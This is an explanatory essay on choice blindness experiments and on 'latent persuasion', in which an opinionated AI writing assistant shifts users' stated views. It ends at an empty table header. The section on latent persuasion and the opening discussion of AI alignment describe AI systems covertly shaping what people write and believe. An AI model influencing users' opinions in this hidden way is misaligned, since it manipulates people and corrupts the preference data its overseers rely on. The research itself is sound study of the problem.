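# Choice blindness and latent persuasion: can people's endorsement be manufactured?

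## What endorsement is taken to show, and how experimenters have tested it

Choice blindness occurs when a person accepts an outcome that differs from the one they chose and doesn't report the mismatch. Psychologists at Lund University in Sweden named the effect in 2005, after an experiment in which participants looked at photographs of two women and pointed to the face they found more attractive. The experimenter used a card trick to hand them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most participants took the photograph and explained the choice. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) illustrates the most striking kind of explanation with someone who points to a blond woman, receives the photograph of a dark-haired woman, and says he chose her for her dark hair.

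A participant who talks like this is endorsing an answer. An endorsement is a statement or act by which a person stands behind an answer, opinion or outcome as their own, such as signing a completed questionnaire or defending a remark when a friend objects. In everyday life, people generally accept an endorsement as settling what the person thinks or prefers. If a man says he prefers the blue coat because it is warmer, a bystander may doubt that it is warmer but is unlikely to tell him that he prefers the green one.

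AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that act in line with their operators' goals and values, also relies heavily on endorsement. When developers train a language model on human ratings, a rater reads two responses to the same request and marks the better one, and this choice is recorded as a preference label. Developers use many such labels to train a reward model, which scores new responses, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. If a label does not reflect what the rater thinks, the reward model is trained on that error.

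Reflective endorsement is also one proposed test of when an AI system may change what a person values. On this view, a change is acceptable if the person stands behind it after considering the matter and their reasons. Any system that people talk to every day will change what some of them value, as teachers and friends do, and a rule against all influence would forbid many changes that people are glad of.

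All of this assumes that people can tell their own views from those someone else has supplied. If they sometimes cannot, an observer has to consider that an endorsement may be manufactured. An endorsement is manufactured if it comes from an intervention the person does not know about and the person would not have given it otherwise. A buyer won over by a car advertisement knows that it is an advertisement, so his enthusiasm is not manufactured. Nor is it manufactured if there was a hidden influence but he would have praised the same car anyway.

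### The face experiment

Johansson and colleagues took their method from stage magic. The experimenter showed the participant two pictures of faces, with a card showing the other face hidden behind each. After the participant pointed to one, the experimenter laid the pictures face down and slid the hidden card across the table, while his sleeve covered the picture the participant had just seen. About two seconds later, the participant picked up the card, and the experimenter asked for the reasons behind the choice.

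In a swapped trial, the experimenter presents an altered or opposite answer as the participant's own. Each of the 120 participants judged 15 pairs, with swaps on the seventh, tenth and fourteenth. The experimenter asked for reasons on these trials and on three ordinary ones. Two participants saw how the trick worked because the experimenter performed it badly. The researchers excluded them, leaving 118 participants and 354 swaps.

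Participants caught 46 of those swaps (13%) as they happened. An on-the-spot report is an objection or correction when the swapped answer appears, and the researchers counted any sign that something had gone wrong. A later report is when a participant says after the task that they had noticed a swap. To collect these, the experimenter interviewed everyone, beginning with open questions, such as what they thought about the experiment, and ending with a full account of the trick. People who then said they had noticed something went through their chosen pictures and picked out the suspicious ones. Participants detected no more than 26% of the swaps, even counting every kind of report and crediting people who also picked out unswapped pictures.

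Before revealing the swaps, the interviewer asked participants who had shown no suspicion whether they would notice if faces were secretly swapped in a hypothetical experiment. Of those who had missed every swap, 84% believed they would.

Even with unlimited time and dissimilar faces, participants caught no more than 27% of the swaps on the spot, so neither haste nor similarity explains the result. Participants had two seconds, five seconds or as long as they liked to view each pair. One set of faces was fairly similar and another much less so (independent raters gave them 5.7 and 3.4 on a ten-point similarity scale). People caught more swaps when they had unlimited time, but the similarity of the faces made no difference.

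Participants who noticed the wrong photograph but were too polite to mention it should sound different from people explaining a real choice, perhaps more hesitant and less detailed, with more nervous laughter. Raters who did not know which explanations came from swapped trials found no difference in laughter, emotional engagement, detail or certainty, and the explanations were about the same length. Participants questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but in only 5% of those explanations.

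Confabulation is sincerely giving reasons that cannot be the ones that produced the choice. The dark-hair answer would be a clear case. Many answers are less clear, because a remark like "she has a nice face" fits either woman. Some participants described the face they had originally picked; the paper's example is someone who praises the smile of a woman who looks solemn in the picture. So the experiment shows that some participants confabulated and makes it likely that more did. Johansson and colleagues also raise a "radical" reading, that people normally confabulate even when explaining choices they really made. Their data cannot be used to test this, because there is no independent record of why participants picked the faces they did.

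The 13% figure applies to people who have no reason to expect a swap. Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most participants would have spotted the swaps immediately if asked to look for them. The faces were also those of strangers, and the choice had no consequences. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, ran a computer version with 60 students in China, who detected 34% of swaps among neutral faces and 18% among sad ones, counting both immediate and later reports. They also cite work by Somerville and McGowan, who found much less choice blindness when participants had a strong preference.

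Silence may hide awareness, too. Unreported detection is noticing a swap and not saying so at the time. Sauerland, Sagana and colleagues (2014), in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, swapped pictures of classroom chairs on 87 German pupils aged 11 to 16. About one in ten objected on the spot, yet more than half reported the swap afterwards, on a questionnaire which suggested that the researchers had manipulated some participants' choices. (Sauerland and colleagues put the share of swaps that stayed undetected after the 2005 experiment at 70%; the original paper's own figure implies at least 74%.)

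People can also reject outcomes they did want. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people did so with very high confidence when they had reached those outcomes through an incorrect action, so an objection is not a perfect guide to what somebody chose either.

### Latent persuasion

A card trick changes a person's answer after they have given it, but a writing assistant can influence them earlier, while they are still looking for words. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) call this latent persuasion, meaning influence that comes from making some opinions easier to express than others, with no open attempt to persuade. They asked 1,506 participants to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote without an assistant, and the others used an opinionated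 assistant, which the researchers had set up to suggest text favouring one side. Both the posts and participants' answers to a survey afterwards reflected the assistant's side.

In open persuasion, somebody composes a message to convince an audience. A nudge changes what people do without a message, by making one option more convenient, for instance as the default. Jakesch and colleagues extend the idea from behaviour to opinion. If a sentence favouring one side is already on the screen, and the writer can accept it word by word with the tab key, then writing a sentence for the other side takes more effort. They add that this influence may be harder to see, because anyone can inspect the order of options on a form, but the opinions built into a language model may be opaque to users, policymakers and even developers. A model may also favour one side by accident, and the side may vary with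 the product and the user.

The two designs provide different evidence that an endorsement was manufactured. On a swapped trial, the experimenter has just seen the participant point to the other face. This still leaves a little doubt, because someone who barely preferred one face might have picked the other a minute later without any trick. Jakesch and colleagues surveyed people after they had written and compared those who had an assistant with those who wrote alone. This comparison can show that the assistant changed opinions on average, but not whose opinions changed.

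### Earlier work on reasons, attitudes and preferences

Long before either experiment, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments and choices. In their view, people asked for a reason rely on a general theory of what would plausibly cause such a choice, and they are right when the theory happens to fit. In one demonstration, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, yet no one mentioned its position as a reason, and when asked about it, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

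Nisbett and Wilson also describe an experiment by Goethals and Reckman (1973) that comes closer to choice blindness. High-school students gave their opinions on busing children to integrate schools. A week or two later they joined a group discussion in which a confederate argued persistently against them, and most of the students who had favoured busing changed sides. The experimenters then asked the students to recall their original opinions, warning that they would check the answers against the first questionnaire. On average, the students who had favoured busing remembered having opposed it. None of them reported that the discussion had changed their position.

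Nisbett and Wilson (1977) conceded that some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking silly, and that their studies do not show people could never be accurate. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) is more critical. It describes their review of earlier research as selective and attributes their own results to demand characteristics, the cues from which participants work out what an experimenter expects. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, present choice blindness as the research programme that the 1977 article had lacked. Choice blindness adds a way to expose an error in a single person, by swapping what they chose. The stocking study could show an error only in the figures for the whole group, because any one shopper might have had some other reason for liking the right-most pair.

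The psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory suggests how someone could come to believe a supplied answer. In this theory, people often learn their own attitudes much as an onlooker would, by seeing what they do and inferring what they must think. A participant who is holding a photograph and hears herself praising it has some evidence that she likes it. Greenwald (1975) quotes a version of the theory that limits such inferences to cases where inner cues are "weak, ambiguous, or uninterpretable". In the main rival, cognitive dissonance theory, people who act against an attitude feel discomfort and revise the attitude to get rid of it. If an experimenter first reminds people of their initial attitude, dissonance theory predicts more change and self-perception theory less, but Greenwald doubted that experiments of this kind could settle the dispute. Either theory could apply to co-writing.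 In the standard experiment, people write an essay against their own view. They tend to move towards the essay's position if they believe they wrote it freely, but not if the experimenter forced them or paid them heavily. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1970 study in which Bem and McConnell asked such writers what they had thought a week earlier, and the writers reported their new opinion as the old one.

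People may also never have had much of a preference to lose track of. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews evidence that people often construct a preference when asked for one, instead of looking up one they already hold. Its main example is the preference reversal, in which people choose one option but put a higher price on the other, though choosing and pricing should rank them the same way. At a Las Vegas casino, Lichtenstein and Slovic offered gamblers one bet with an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips (and otherwise losing 24), and another with a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 (and otherwise losing 5). Both bets are worth nine chips on average. Gamblers chose them about equally often, but of those who chose the safer bet, 87% set a higher selling price on the riskier one. In a later study, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman attributed 90% of such reversals to the change in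 the method of asking. Economists tried hard to eliminate the effect, and two teams eventually did, in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

If a preference for one of two strangers' faces is constructed in this way, a participant may construct one preference while pointing and another while holding the wrong card. The second endorsement could then be sincere and still not last. Simon et al. (2008) found that the shifts in preference that occur while people make a decision had disappeared a week later in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another.

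## The survey that reversed people's moral answers

Few people care much which of two strangers is better looking, so the face experiment left open whether choice blindness extends to opinions that matter to people. Moore and Haggard (2006), in their *Commentary on 'How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know'*, called the choice of a face "decidedly unimportant". They argued that a participant holding the wrong photograph could either accept that her action had failed or invent reasons that made it look successful, and that inventing reasons was easier in such an artificial situation. They said it would be convincing to show the same effect with moral decisions, which they presumed would resist confabulation better.

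In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg of the Lund group had people in a park rate moral statements on a paper questionnaire, secretly reversed two of them, and asked the participants to explain their ratings. Participants corrected slightly under half of the reversals.

### How the questionnaire worked

Strandberg (2020) writes in his doctoral thesis, *The malleability of political attitudes*, that the team tried tiny magnets, vanishing ink and a pen hidden in a false thumb before adapting a stage routine called "out to lunch". In the routine, a spectator writes on a piece of paper, keeps it in her pocket, and later finds different words on it. As in the routine, the survey's trick happens in the participant's own hands.

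Each questionnaire had 12 statements on two pages attached to a clipboard. The researchers printed the first page with two statements reversed, then covered the statements with a lightly glued slip of paper carrying the original versions. They blackened the slip's edges so that it blended in with the page. A participant read the statements on the slip and marked her ratings on the page itself. To reach the second page, she folded the first one over the back of the clipboard, where the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue. When she turned back to the first page, the slip stayed on the clipboard, and her ratings now stood next to the reversed statements. The experimenter then asked her to read three of the statements aloud, including the two reversed ones, and explain her ratings.

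The scale ran from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree), with 5 as neutral. Suppose a participant gave an 8 to the statement that large-scale government surveillance of email and internet traffic ought to be forbidden as a means of fighting international crime and terrorism. After the slip came off, her 8 stood beside a statement that such surveillance ought to be permitted. That is equivalent to a 2 for forbidding it, so the swap moved her rating six points. A swap moves any rating by twice its distance from the midpoint, so a 9 moves eight points, a 6 moves two, and a 5 doesn't move. The researchers therefore excluded the 36 of 320 swapped trials in which participants had given neutral ratings. They excluded another 13 because of technical failures, leaving 271.

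The 160 participants (100 of them women) were aged 17 to 69, with an average age of 29.5. Eighty-one rated abstract moral principles, such as whether protecting citizens' personal integrity is more important for a society than promoting their welfare. The other 79 rated current issues, chosen from the Swedish news as concrete cases of the same principles. Besides surveillance, the reversible issues were Israel's use of violence in its conflict with Hamas, buying sex in countries where it is legal, and hiding immigrants whom the Swedish government had scheduled to return home. Hall and colleagues expected people to catch fewer swaps among the principles, because an abstract principle leaves more room for exceptions.

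The researchers collected on-the-spot and later reports of noticing, much as in the face experiment. Participants counted as having noticed even if they said only that they must have misunderstood the question the first time. The totals below combine both kinds of report.

| Statements rated | On-the-spot reports | Later reports | All corrected swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral principles | 33.8% | 10.6% | 44.4% |
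| Current issues | 48.6% | 1.4% | 50.0% |
| Overall | 41.3% | 4.4% | 47.2% |

These figures come from the paper's table, where the figures for later reports contain small inconsistencies. The table gives 10.6% for the principles, but the text gives 8%. The overall figure of 4.4% also looks too low. The two groups were almost the same size, so a figure near 6% would fit both groups' results and the total. These discrepancies are too small to affect the main result.

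Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one reversal. This is higher than the share of all reversals accepted, because most participants had two chances to miss one.

Moore and Haggard were partly right. Participants caught 13% of the swaps on the spot in the face experiment and 41% in the survey. The comparison is loose because the survey also made it easier to object. People sometimes misread a question or mark the wrong end of a scale, so participants could correct an answer without accusing anyone. Almost everyone who objected blamed their own mistake, and almost nobody realised that the statements had changed. Most of them moved the rating to the opposite end of the scale, choosing the exact opposite number in about 90% of these cases.

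### Who corrected the reversals

People who had agreed or disagreed strongly were more likely to correct a reversal. The correlation was modest for the principles (.25) and stronger for the current issues (.45). But participants who had chosen a 1 or a 9 left 31.4% of the reversals uncorrected, even though these changed complete agreement to complete disagreement or vice versa.

Hall and colleagues note that this pattern is hard to interpret. A strong rating also moves further when the statement flips, so people may have noticed the larger jump without holding firmer opinions. Strandberg, Hall and colleagues (2019) partly separated the two explanations in *Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm*. They gave 118 people, most of them students, a political survey on a tablet, which moved three of each person's answers to a random point on the other side of the scale.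 Participants corrected 58.4% of these changes. The strength of the original answer predicted correction well, while the distance the answer had moved past the midpoint had a smaller and uncertain effect. This suggests that strongly stated opinions are harder to reverse.

Political activity is a less reliable predictor. In the 2012 survey, politically active people who rated current issues caught more swaps on the spot than those who rated principles. After allowing for this, the researchers found no difference in on-the-spot reports between the two sets of statements, and so no sign that abstraction by itself made people easier to fool. The 2019 experiment found no clear effect of political involvement. It estimated that involved people made more corrections, but only about a fifth of the participants were involved, too few to establish whether involvement matters.

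Hall and colleagues asked people how strong their moral opinions were in general, and those who claimed strong opinions corrected no more swaps than the rest. Age, gender and time spent on the questionnaire made no difference either. A general question is a crude measure, because someone can have strong moral opinions and still be unsure about surveillance. Strandberg and colleagues therefore asked about each issue separately, including how important it was to the participant and how confident they were in their view. After accounting for the strength of the answer, they found that neither importance nor confidence clearly improved predictions of which swaps participants would correct. They caution that the small sample may have hidden some relationships, but so far there is little evidence that researchers can identify firm answers by asking people how firmly they hold them.

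### What people said in defence of the reversed answers

A participant might accept a reversed answer without thinking and then go back to her real opinion as soon as she starts talking. To find out how often this happened, Hall and colleagues transcribed the recorded conversations, removed everything the experimenter had said and any explicit mention of which way the participant had answered, and gave the transcripts to three independent raters. The raters, who didn't know the original ratings, judged from each explanation how strongly the speaker agreed or disagreed with the statement, using the same nine-point scale.

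On accepted swaps, the raters' scores had a correlation of .71 with the number on the page, taken as an answer to the reversed statement. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would be no relationship. If participants had mostly returned to their original opinions, the correlation would have been negative, because they would have argued against surveillance when the page showed them agreeing with it. For unaltered answers, the correlation was .59. So a listener could infer the position on the page from a participant's explanation at least as well when that position was the reverse of her original answer.

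Hall and colleagues also take the correlation as evidence that people argued more strongly for more extreme reversed ratings. This inference is less secure because most accepted ratings were well to one side of the midpoint. Raters who correctly judged only the direction of each argument could therefore have produced much of the correlation.

The researchers also sorted the explanations by which side they supported, assigning an explanation to a side only if all three raters agreed. By this standard, 53% of participants argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. On the unaltered statements, people mostly argued for the view they had marked. If the reversals came mainly from people changing their minds during the conversation, as sometimes happens without any trick, the unaltered statements should have produced many reversals too.

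These transcripts are better evidence of confabulation than the explanations in the face experiment, where a remark about a nice face could apply to either woman. Someone who rated surveillance as something to forbid cannot have done so because of an argument for allowing it. Strandberg's thesis gives an example from the 2019 experiment. Asked whether people should be free to download copyrighted material for personal use, a man put his agreement at 85 out of 100, and the tablet changed this to 10. He explained that downloading costs people in the entertainment industry part of their income, though he admitted that he downloads things all the time and that it might be strange for him to oppose it. He ended by saying he felt split. His old opinion had not vanished entirely, but he treated it as an awkward fact about his behaviour and kept defending the new one.

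In an interview for Corbyn's news report *People Can Be Tricked into Reversing Their Opinions on Morality* (2012), Liane Young, a psychologist at Boston College, concluded from this that if somebody fools her into thinking she endorses a view, she will find the reasons for it herself.

The finding partly fits Jonathan Haidt's influential social intuitionist model, which holds that people usually make moral judgments by quick intuition and put together their reasons afterwards. The transcripts do contain reasons of this kind. But Hall and colleagues argue that if intuition drives moral judgment, the reversed statements should have felt wrong and more people should have objected. They conclude that deliberation and argument may play a larger part than they do in Haidt's model.

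*Is the Emotional Dog Blind to Its Choices?* tried to reconcile the model with choice blindness. Participants judged whether various kinds of behaviour were wrong. Later they reread some of the descriptions and were shown the opposite answer as if it were their own. Half saw the answer while rereading and half saw it only afterwards. The researchers expected the second group to reject it more often, because its members would have had time to form a fresh intuition first. They found no difference between the groups.

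### Weaknesses in the design

After a participant had read a statement aloud, the experimenter summed up her supposed view in a question that began "so you do agree that" or "so you don't agree that", to make sure she understood what her rating meant. The question makes it harder to explain the result by saying that people read the statement aloud without taking it in. But the experimenter was also attributing the view to her, and some people will say yes to a stranger to keep a conversation going. The researchers tried to reduce this pressure by telling participants that there was no time limit, that the team had no moral or political agenda, and that nobody would judge or dispute their opinions. They didn't run a version without the question, so nobody knows how many more people would have corrected the answer if the experimenter had waited.

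Some participants may also have noticed a mismatch and kept quiet. Hall and colleagues think this is unlikely because people seemed genuinely surprised when they learned about the trick.

Some of the statements and their reversals are also not strict opposites. One version of the immigration item called it morally deplorable to hide people who are due to leave the country, and the other called it morally commendable. Someone who thinks it is neither can consistently disagree with both. Someone can also consistently reject both the view that morality means following society's rules rather than weighing consequences and the view that it means weighing consequences regardless of the rules. The researchers would count either person as having accepted a reversal. The surveillance item leaves much less room for this, because it is hard to agree both that surveillance ought to be forbidden and that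 it ought to be permitted. Correction rates did not differ between the statements, so loose opposites probably don't explain most of the effect. But the four statements shared roughly 135 trials in each group, so the researchers could have missed a moderate difference.

Hall and colleagues suggest that, without the debriefing, the reversed attitudes might have become lasting parts of people's ideology. They did not measure anyone's attitudes again, so their data can't show whether this would have happened. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues later found lasting changes in two experiments, reported in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018).

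Recruiting in a park drew a wider range of people than a typical psychology laboratory, where most participants are students. But the participants were volunteers who were out walking and willing to discuss morality with a stranger, so the 69% figure is not an estimate for Sweden as a whole. Tania Lombrozo, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Corbyn that the experiment was creative and careful, but she wanted to see it repeated with more diverse participants and with questions closer to daily life, such as the ethics of eating meat. That would be a demanding test, because most people act on their view of eating meat several times a week, whereas few of the participants have probably had to decide whether to hide an immigrant.

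### Unreal attitudes, meaningless scales or open minds

Hall and colleagues dislike both of the obvious ways to interpret their results. The first is that an attitude isn't real if its owner will defend the opposite a moment later. Researchers could then use choice blindness as a test, and count an opinion as an attitude only if the person rejects a reversed version of it. But people failed this test on about half of the swaps, even though Hall and colleagues had picked issues prominent in the news. They are unwilling to conclude that half the Swedish population has no articulated attitudes on such issues. They add that people would presumably fail even more often on ordinary market research questions, such as ones about nasal decongestants.

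This objection shows that the conclusion is unwelcome, but not that it is false. Someone impressed by the evidence that people construct preferences when asked might accept the conclusion. Hall and colleagues could give a better reply by citing their own remark that whether attitudes are constructed or stored implies little about how stable they are. A person who works out her view of surveillance from scratch each time may still reach the same answer.

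The other interpretation is that the participants had real attitudes all along and the survey's nine-point scale failed to record them. Hall and colleagues answer that their survey was a typical one, and that the accepted reversals moved people's answers by 4.4 points on average. Survey researchers often build theories on much smaller differences, so if this scale is meaningless, a great deal of published research is also in doubt. They add that a critic would have to persuade the participants themselves, who often argued convincingly for the reversed position. This second reply is weak, because a fluent argument for the new answer doesn't show that the old one was accurate.

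The corrections are stronger evidence that the scale measures something, because people could hardly have reproduced their first answers so closely if those answers had been arbitrary. Most people who objected on the spot restored the exact rating they had given before. In the 2019 experiment, participants who corrected an answer drew a new mark on a 100-point scale, on average about nine points from the original.

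One interpretation does not have to cover everybody. The same questionnaire may record a settled opinion from one person and a passing one from the next, and about three in ten participants did not accept a single reversal. The two kinds of answer look identical on the form, but Hall and colleagues propose using swaps to tell them apart. Researchers could alter answers by different amounts to find out how large a change has to be before a person notices it. Hall and colleagues also suggest examining whether choice blindness helps to explain why people's stated attitudes so often fail to predict their behaviour. The 2012 survey could not test this because it did not follow anyone's behaviour.

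Their third reading is more flattering to the participants. They argue that a person may have good reason to distrust her own extreme opinions on a question as complicated as the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and that someone who never departs from a principle may simply be rigid. The participant may see sensitivity to context where an experimenter sees too much dependence on it. The experimenters offered no arguments for either side, so the participants did all the persuading themselves. Hall told Corbyn, "I don't feel we have exposed people or fooled them", and said that the trick had shown how open and flexible people can be.

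Flexibility explains how people found arguments for the other side better than it explains why they didn't notice they had changed sides. An open-minded person who hears a strong case for surveillance may be persuaded, but she will usually know that she has changed her mind, and she can go back and check the argument. These participants had heard no argument when they accepted the reversed answer. They had only a false record of their own opinion. The average rating on accepted swaps was 2.8 or 7.2, depending on the direction, which is more than two points from neutral, so these weren't mainly people hesitating near the middle of the scale. Participants too unsure to take a side could have marked the midpoint, as they did on 36 of the 320 swapped trials.

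## Altered political answers and voting intentions

Researchers can use elections to test whether accepting a false answer affects a later decision, which the moral survey could not show. A voter who has just defended a higher petrol tax and a revived wealth tax has some reason to vote for the parties that propose them. Researchers have altered people's political answers shortly before elections in Sweden, Argentina and the United States. Participants in all three countries left most of the alterations uncorrected, but only the team in Sweden found that people also changed how they intended to vote.

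### Sweden, 2010

Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, ran their experiment late in a general election campaign between a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens and a conservative one. They approached people in Malmö and Lund and excluded anyone who did not plan to vote or had already voted by post. The results cover 160 people, whose average age was about 30.

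Participants first marked their voting intention on a 100 mm line that ran from extremely certain support for the left to extremely certain support for the right, with undecided in the middle. They then rated 12 statements on issues that divided the coalitions, such as whether to raise petrol taxes, permit private hospitals or bring back the wealth tax. Meanwhile the experimenter watched their pen and secretly filled in a second sheet with ratings that favoured the other side. This sheet had glue on its back and lay hidden under a notebook. When the participant handed over the questionnaire, the experimenter put the notebook down on it, and the false ratings stuck on top of the real ones.

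The more one-sided a participant's answers were, the more of them the experimenter altered. On average, the experimenter altered 6.8 answers and moved each by 36 mm on a 100 mm scale. The participant explained about four of the altered answers. The experimenter then laid a transparent sheet, coloured red for the left and blue for the right, over the form, and together they counted the answers on each side. After explaining this summary score, the participant marked their voting intention again. A control group of 47 people went through the same steps with unaltered answers.

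Participants corrected 22% of the altered answers they had to explain, and 47% of participants corrected nothing. As in the moral survey, those who made corrections blamed the altered answers on their own mistakes, and only one person suspected that the researchers had tampered with her answers.

The paper's abstract also reports that 92% of participants "accepted and endorsed" the altered score. Participants could correct answers right up to the final count, and enough corrections would have returned the score to their own side, but that rarely happened. The 92% are those whose score still contradicted their original position, and all of them accepted it as their own. The figure therefore adds little to the 22%. As Hall and colleagues point out, anyone who has accepted the answers can see how they add up, and so has reason to endorse the total.

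The second question about voting intention is the more informative test, because a vote doesn't follow from the sum in the same way. On average, participants moved 15.9 mm towards the coalition favoured by the false score, compared with 1.7 mm towards the true score in the control group. Participants given a false score tended to move further when it was more one-sided, though the correlation was modest (.28).

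Hall and colleagues report that 48% of participants were willing to consider changing coalition, while polls at the time put the share of voters open to a swing at 10% or less. The 48% combines four groups, whose rounded percentages add up to 47:

- 10% switched from one coalition to the other.
- 19% went from supporting a coalition to being undecided.
- 6% went from being undecided to supporting a coalition.
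- 12% were undecided both before and after.

Only the first group switched, about 11 people (10% of the 113 with altered answers). They moved 71 mm on average, and changes in the control group varied so little that hardly anyone there can have moved that far. The last group did not change category. Since 18% of the sample was undecided before the trick, the gap between 48% and 10% overstates the trick's effect. The trick can account for at most the 29% who abandoned a coalition they had supported, plus the few who stopped being undecided.

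According to Strandberg's thesis, 45% of participants shifted toward the false score. This total seems to leave out people who were undecided throughout and to include another 10% who moved at least 20 mm without changing category. It may be slightly too high, because the figures for the newly decided group vary so widely that some of its members probably moved away from the false score.

People who kept their voting intention had been somewhat more certain of it at the start. About half of those who were not influenced mentioned their ideological identity or how they had voted before. Some had still clearly believed the false score, including one who said with relief during the debriefing, "I'm not a social democrat after all!"

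Hall and colleagues think they underestimated how open people were to changing their vote, because someone who has already stated a voting intention has a reason to repeat it. But a participant who had just agreed with the experimenter that most of her answers favoured the right might have felt awkward marking the left again. The experiment cannot show which effect was stronger.

### Argentina, 2015

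*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) adapted the Swedish method for Argentina's presidential runoff between Daniel Scioli, the governing Peronists' candidate, and Mauricio Macri of the opposition. In the week before the vote, three trained magicians posed as political researchers on the streets of Buenos Aires. They had 56 people fill in a questionnaire with 12 statements, switched it for one with altered answers, and asked them to explain some of the answers.

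Participants noticed something wrong with 40% of the 131 altered answers they had to explain, and like the Swedes they blamed themselves. The experimenters then added up the answers so that each person's total favored the candidate they opposed. None of the participants who had named a candidate at the start changed their mind. Afterwards they mostly said that strong feelings kept them from voting for the other party, or that the questions had not captured their real beliefs.

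Rieznik and colleagues describe this as nobody endorsing the score. In the Swedish experiment, participants endorsed the score by accepting it as a summary of their answers, which they could do without changing their vote. So the 92% in Sweden and the zero in Argentina measure different things. The Argentine figure should be compared with the one in ten Swedes who switched.

A web version of the survey reached far more people. El Gato y La Caja, an online science communication community, posted it on social media, and 3,106 people finished it. The program showed them four of their answers again, one at a time. For the 2,472 people in the treatment group, it had altered the second and fourth. Altered answers always appeared at 40 or 60 on a 100-point scale, whichever was on the opposite side of the midpoint from the original. Participants rated their confidence in each answer and then said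 whether they wanted to change it.

They chose to change 45% of the altered answers. They also chose to change about 7% of the unaltered ones, so a few of these requests may have been ordinary changes of mind. (The paper says both that 74% of the treatment group caught at least one alteration and that 36% caught neither, which is impossible. Its later count of 816 people who caught neither is about a third of the group.)

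At the end, the researchers told participants, whatever their answers, that a complex algorithm had found their opinions closer to those of the candidate they did not intend to vote for. They used terms like "machine learning" to make this sound scientific. Five percent of the treatment group then changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of the control group. Chance could easily produce that difference (p = 0.24), although the data would also fit a true effect of up to about three percentage points.

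The control group seems to have received the same false announcement. If so, the comparison tests only the effect of the two altered answers. But no more than 5% of the treatment group changed their intention after seeing both the altered answers and a false score, which limits how large the combined effect could have been.

#### Lower confidence in altered answers

Rieznik and colleagues also looked for signs of doubt among the 816 people who had let both alterations stand. Of these, 60% were less confident in the two altered answers than in the two unaltered ones. If the alterations had made no difference, only about one person in six would have shown this pattern.

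Part of the difference in confidence arises because the altered answers were all close to the midpoint, where people tend to be less confident. The researchers therefore compared undetected alterations with unaltered answers at similar points on the scale. Average confidence was 74.2 out of 100 for the altered answers and 80.4 for the others, and it was lower for the altered answers on each of the 12 statements. The researchers call this "unconscious detection of self-deception" and propose that some mechanism in the brain monitors the explanations people give themselves.

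A gap of six points is weak evidence for such a mechanism. The altered answers always came second and fourth, so their position could have contributed to the gap. Someone who noticed an alteration but didn't bother to correct it might also have reported lower confidence. Still, the gap suggests that some people accept a false answer with reservations that wouldn't show up in a count of corrections.

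Which alterations people caught also depended on their politics. Government supporters were better at catching changes to statements about welfare and the distribution of wealth, while opposition voters were better at catching changes to statements about corruption. In Rieznik and colleagues' street experiment, the detection rate rose from 14% for the weakest opinions to only 40% for the strongest, which doesn't support their conclusion that it is almost impossible to trick someone who agrees very strongly with a statement.

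### The United States, 2016

In *Depolarizing American voters*, Strandberg, Olson and colleagues (2020) moved people's answers towards the middle instead of to the other side. They recruited people in New York during the week of the first presidential debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. Participants compared the candidates on 12 leadership traits, such as courage and experience, by marking a point on a line between their photographs. The researchers labelled the middle 30% of the line "open-minded".

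Experimenters altered the answers of 69 people with the same pasted slip as in Sweden, moving an average of 8.5 answers per person closer to the middle. Participants corrected 12% of the altered answers they had to explain. One man had rated Clinton as more experienced than Trump, placing his mark 94% of the way to her side, and the experimenter moved it to 59%. The man explained the altered answer by saying that Trump was a successful businessman, that Clinton had spent years in office, and that both were really experienced.

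Only 25% of these participants had originally given mostly open-minded answers, but the false summary described 97% of them as having done so. When the experimenter asked why, 94% justified the description, about the same as the 90% of the control group who justified their true scores. Strandberg and colleagues counted an explanation as a justification only if two independent judges agreed that it was one.

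The New York sample included hardly any Trump voters, so the researchers repeated the experiment online with 498 Americans a few days before the election. The software moved five answers towards the middle for each of the 405 people in the experimental group, who corrected 41% of the changes. Clinton supporters corrected an average of 2.3 of the five changes and Trump supporters 2.4. Both groups began with about two open-minded answers out of 12 and ended with about five. Among Clinton supporters, 71% justified the false description, as did 73% of Trump supporters. The sample included only 75 Trump supporters, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, and the paper's subtitle, which calls Democrats and Republicans "equally susceptible", is a little stronger than the data allow.

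The participants' overall view of the candidates hardly changed. In New York, the gap between their ratings of Clinton's and Trump's competence was 53 points in the experimental group and 48 in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Online, participants rated their preference from 0 (Trump) to 100 (Clinton). The average was 64 with altered answers and 69 without, which could also be due to chance. The online test is weaker because it pools Clinton and Trump supporters, whose shifts would have partly cancelled out if both groups had moved towards the middle.

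Strandberg and colleagues claim only that false feedback can, "at least momentarily", make people see themselves as more open towards competing candidates, and they say they did not intend it as a practical way to influence voters. They also acknowledge that "open-minded" is a flattering label and that people might have reacted differently to "wishy-washy" or even "moderate". The label matters when interpreting the 94%, because the paper's example of a clear justification is "My parents raised me to be open-minded", which a person can say without having changed their mind about Trump.

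### Why the Swedish and Argentine results differ

The table covers only the participants whose answers the researchers altered, except where it mentions a control group.

| Experiment | People | Alterations per person | Corrected or detected | Vote or candidate preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
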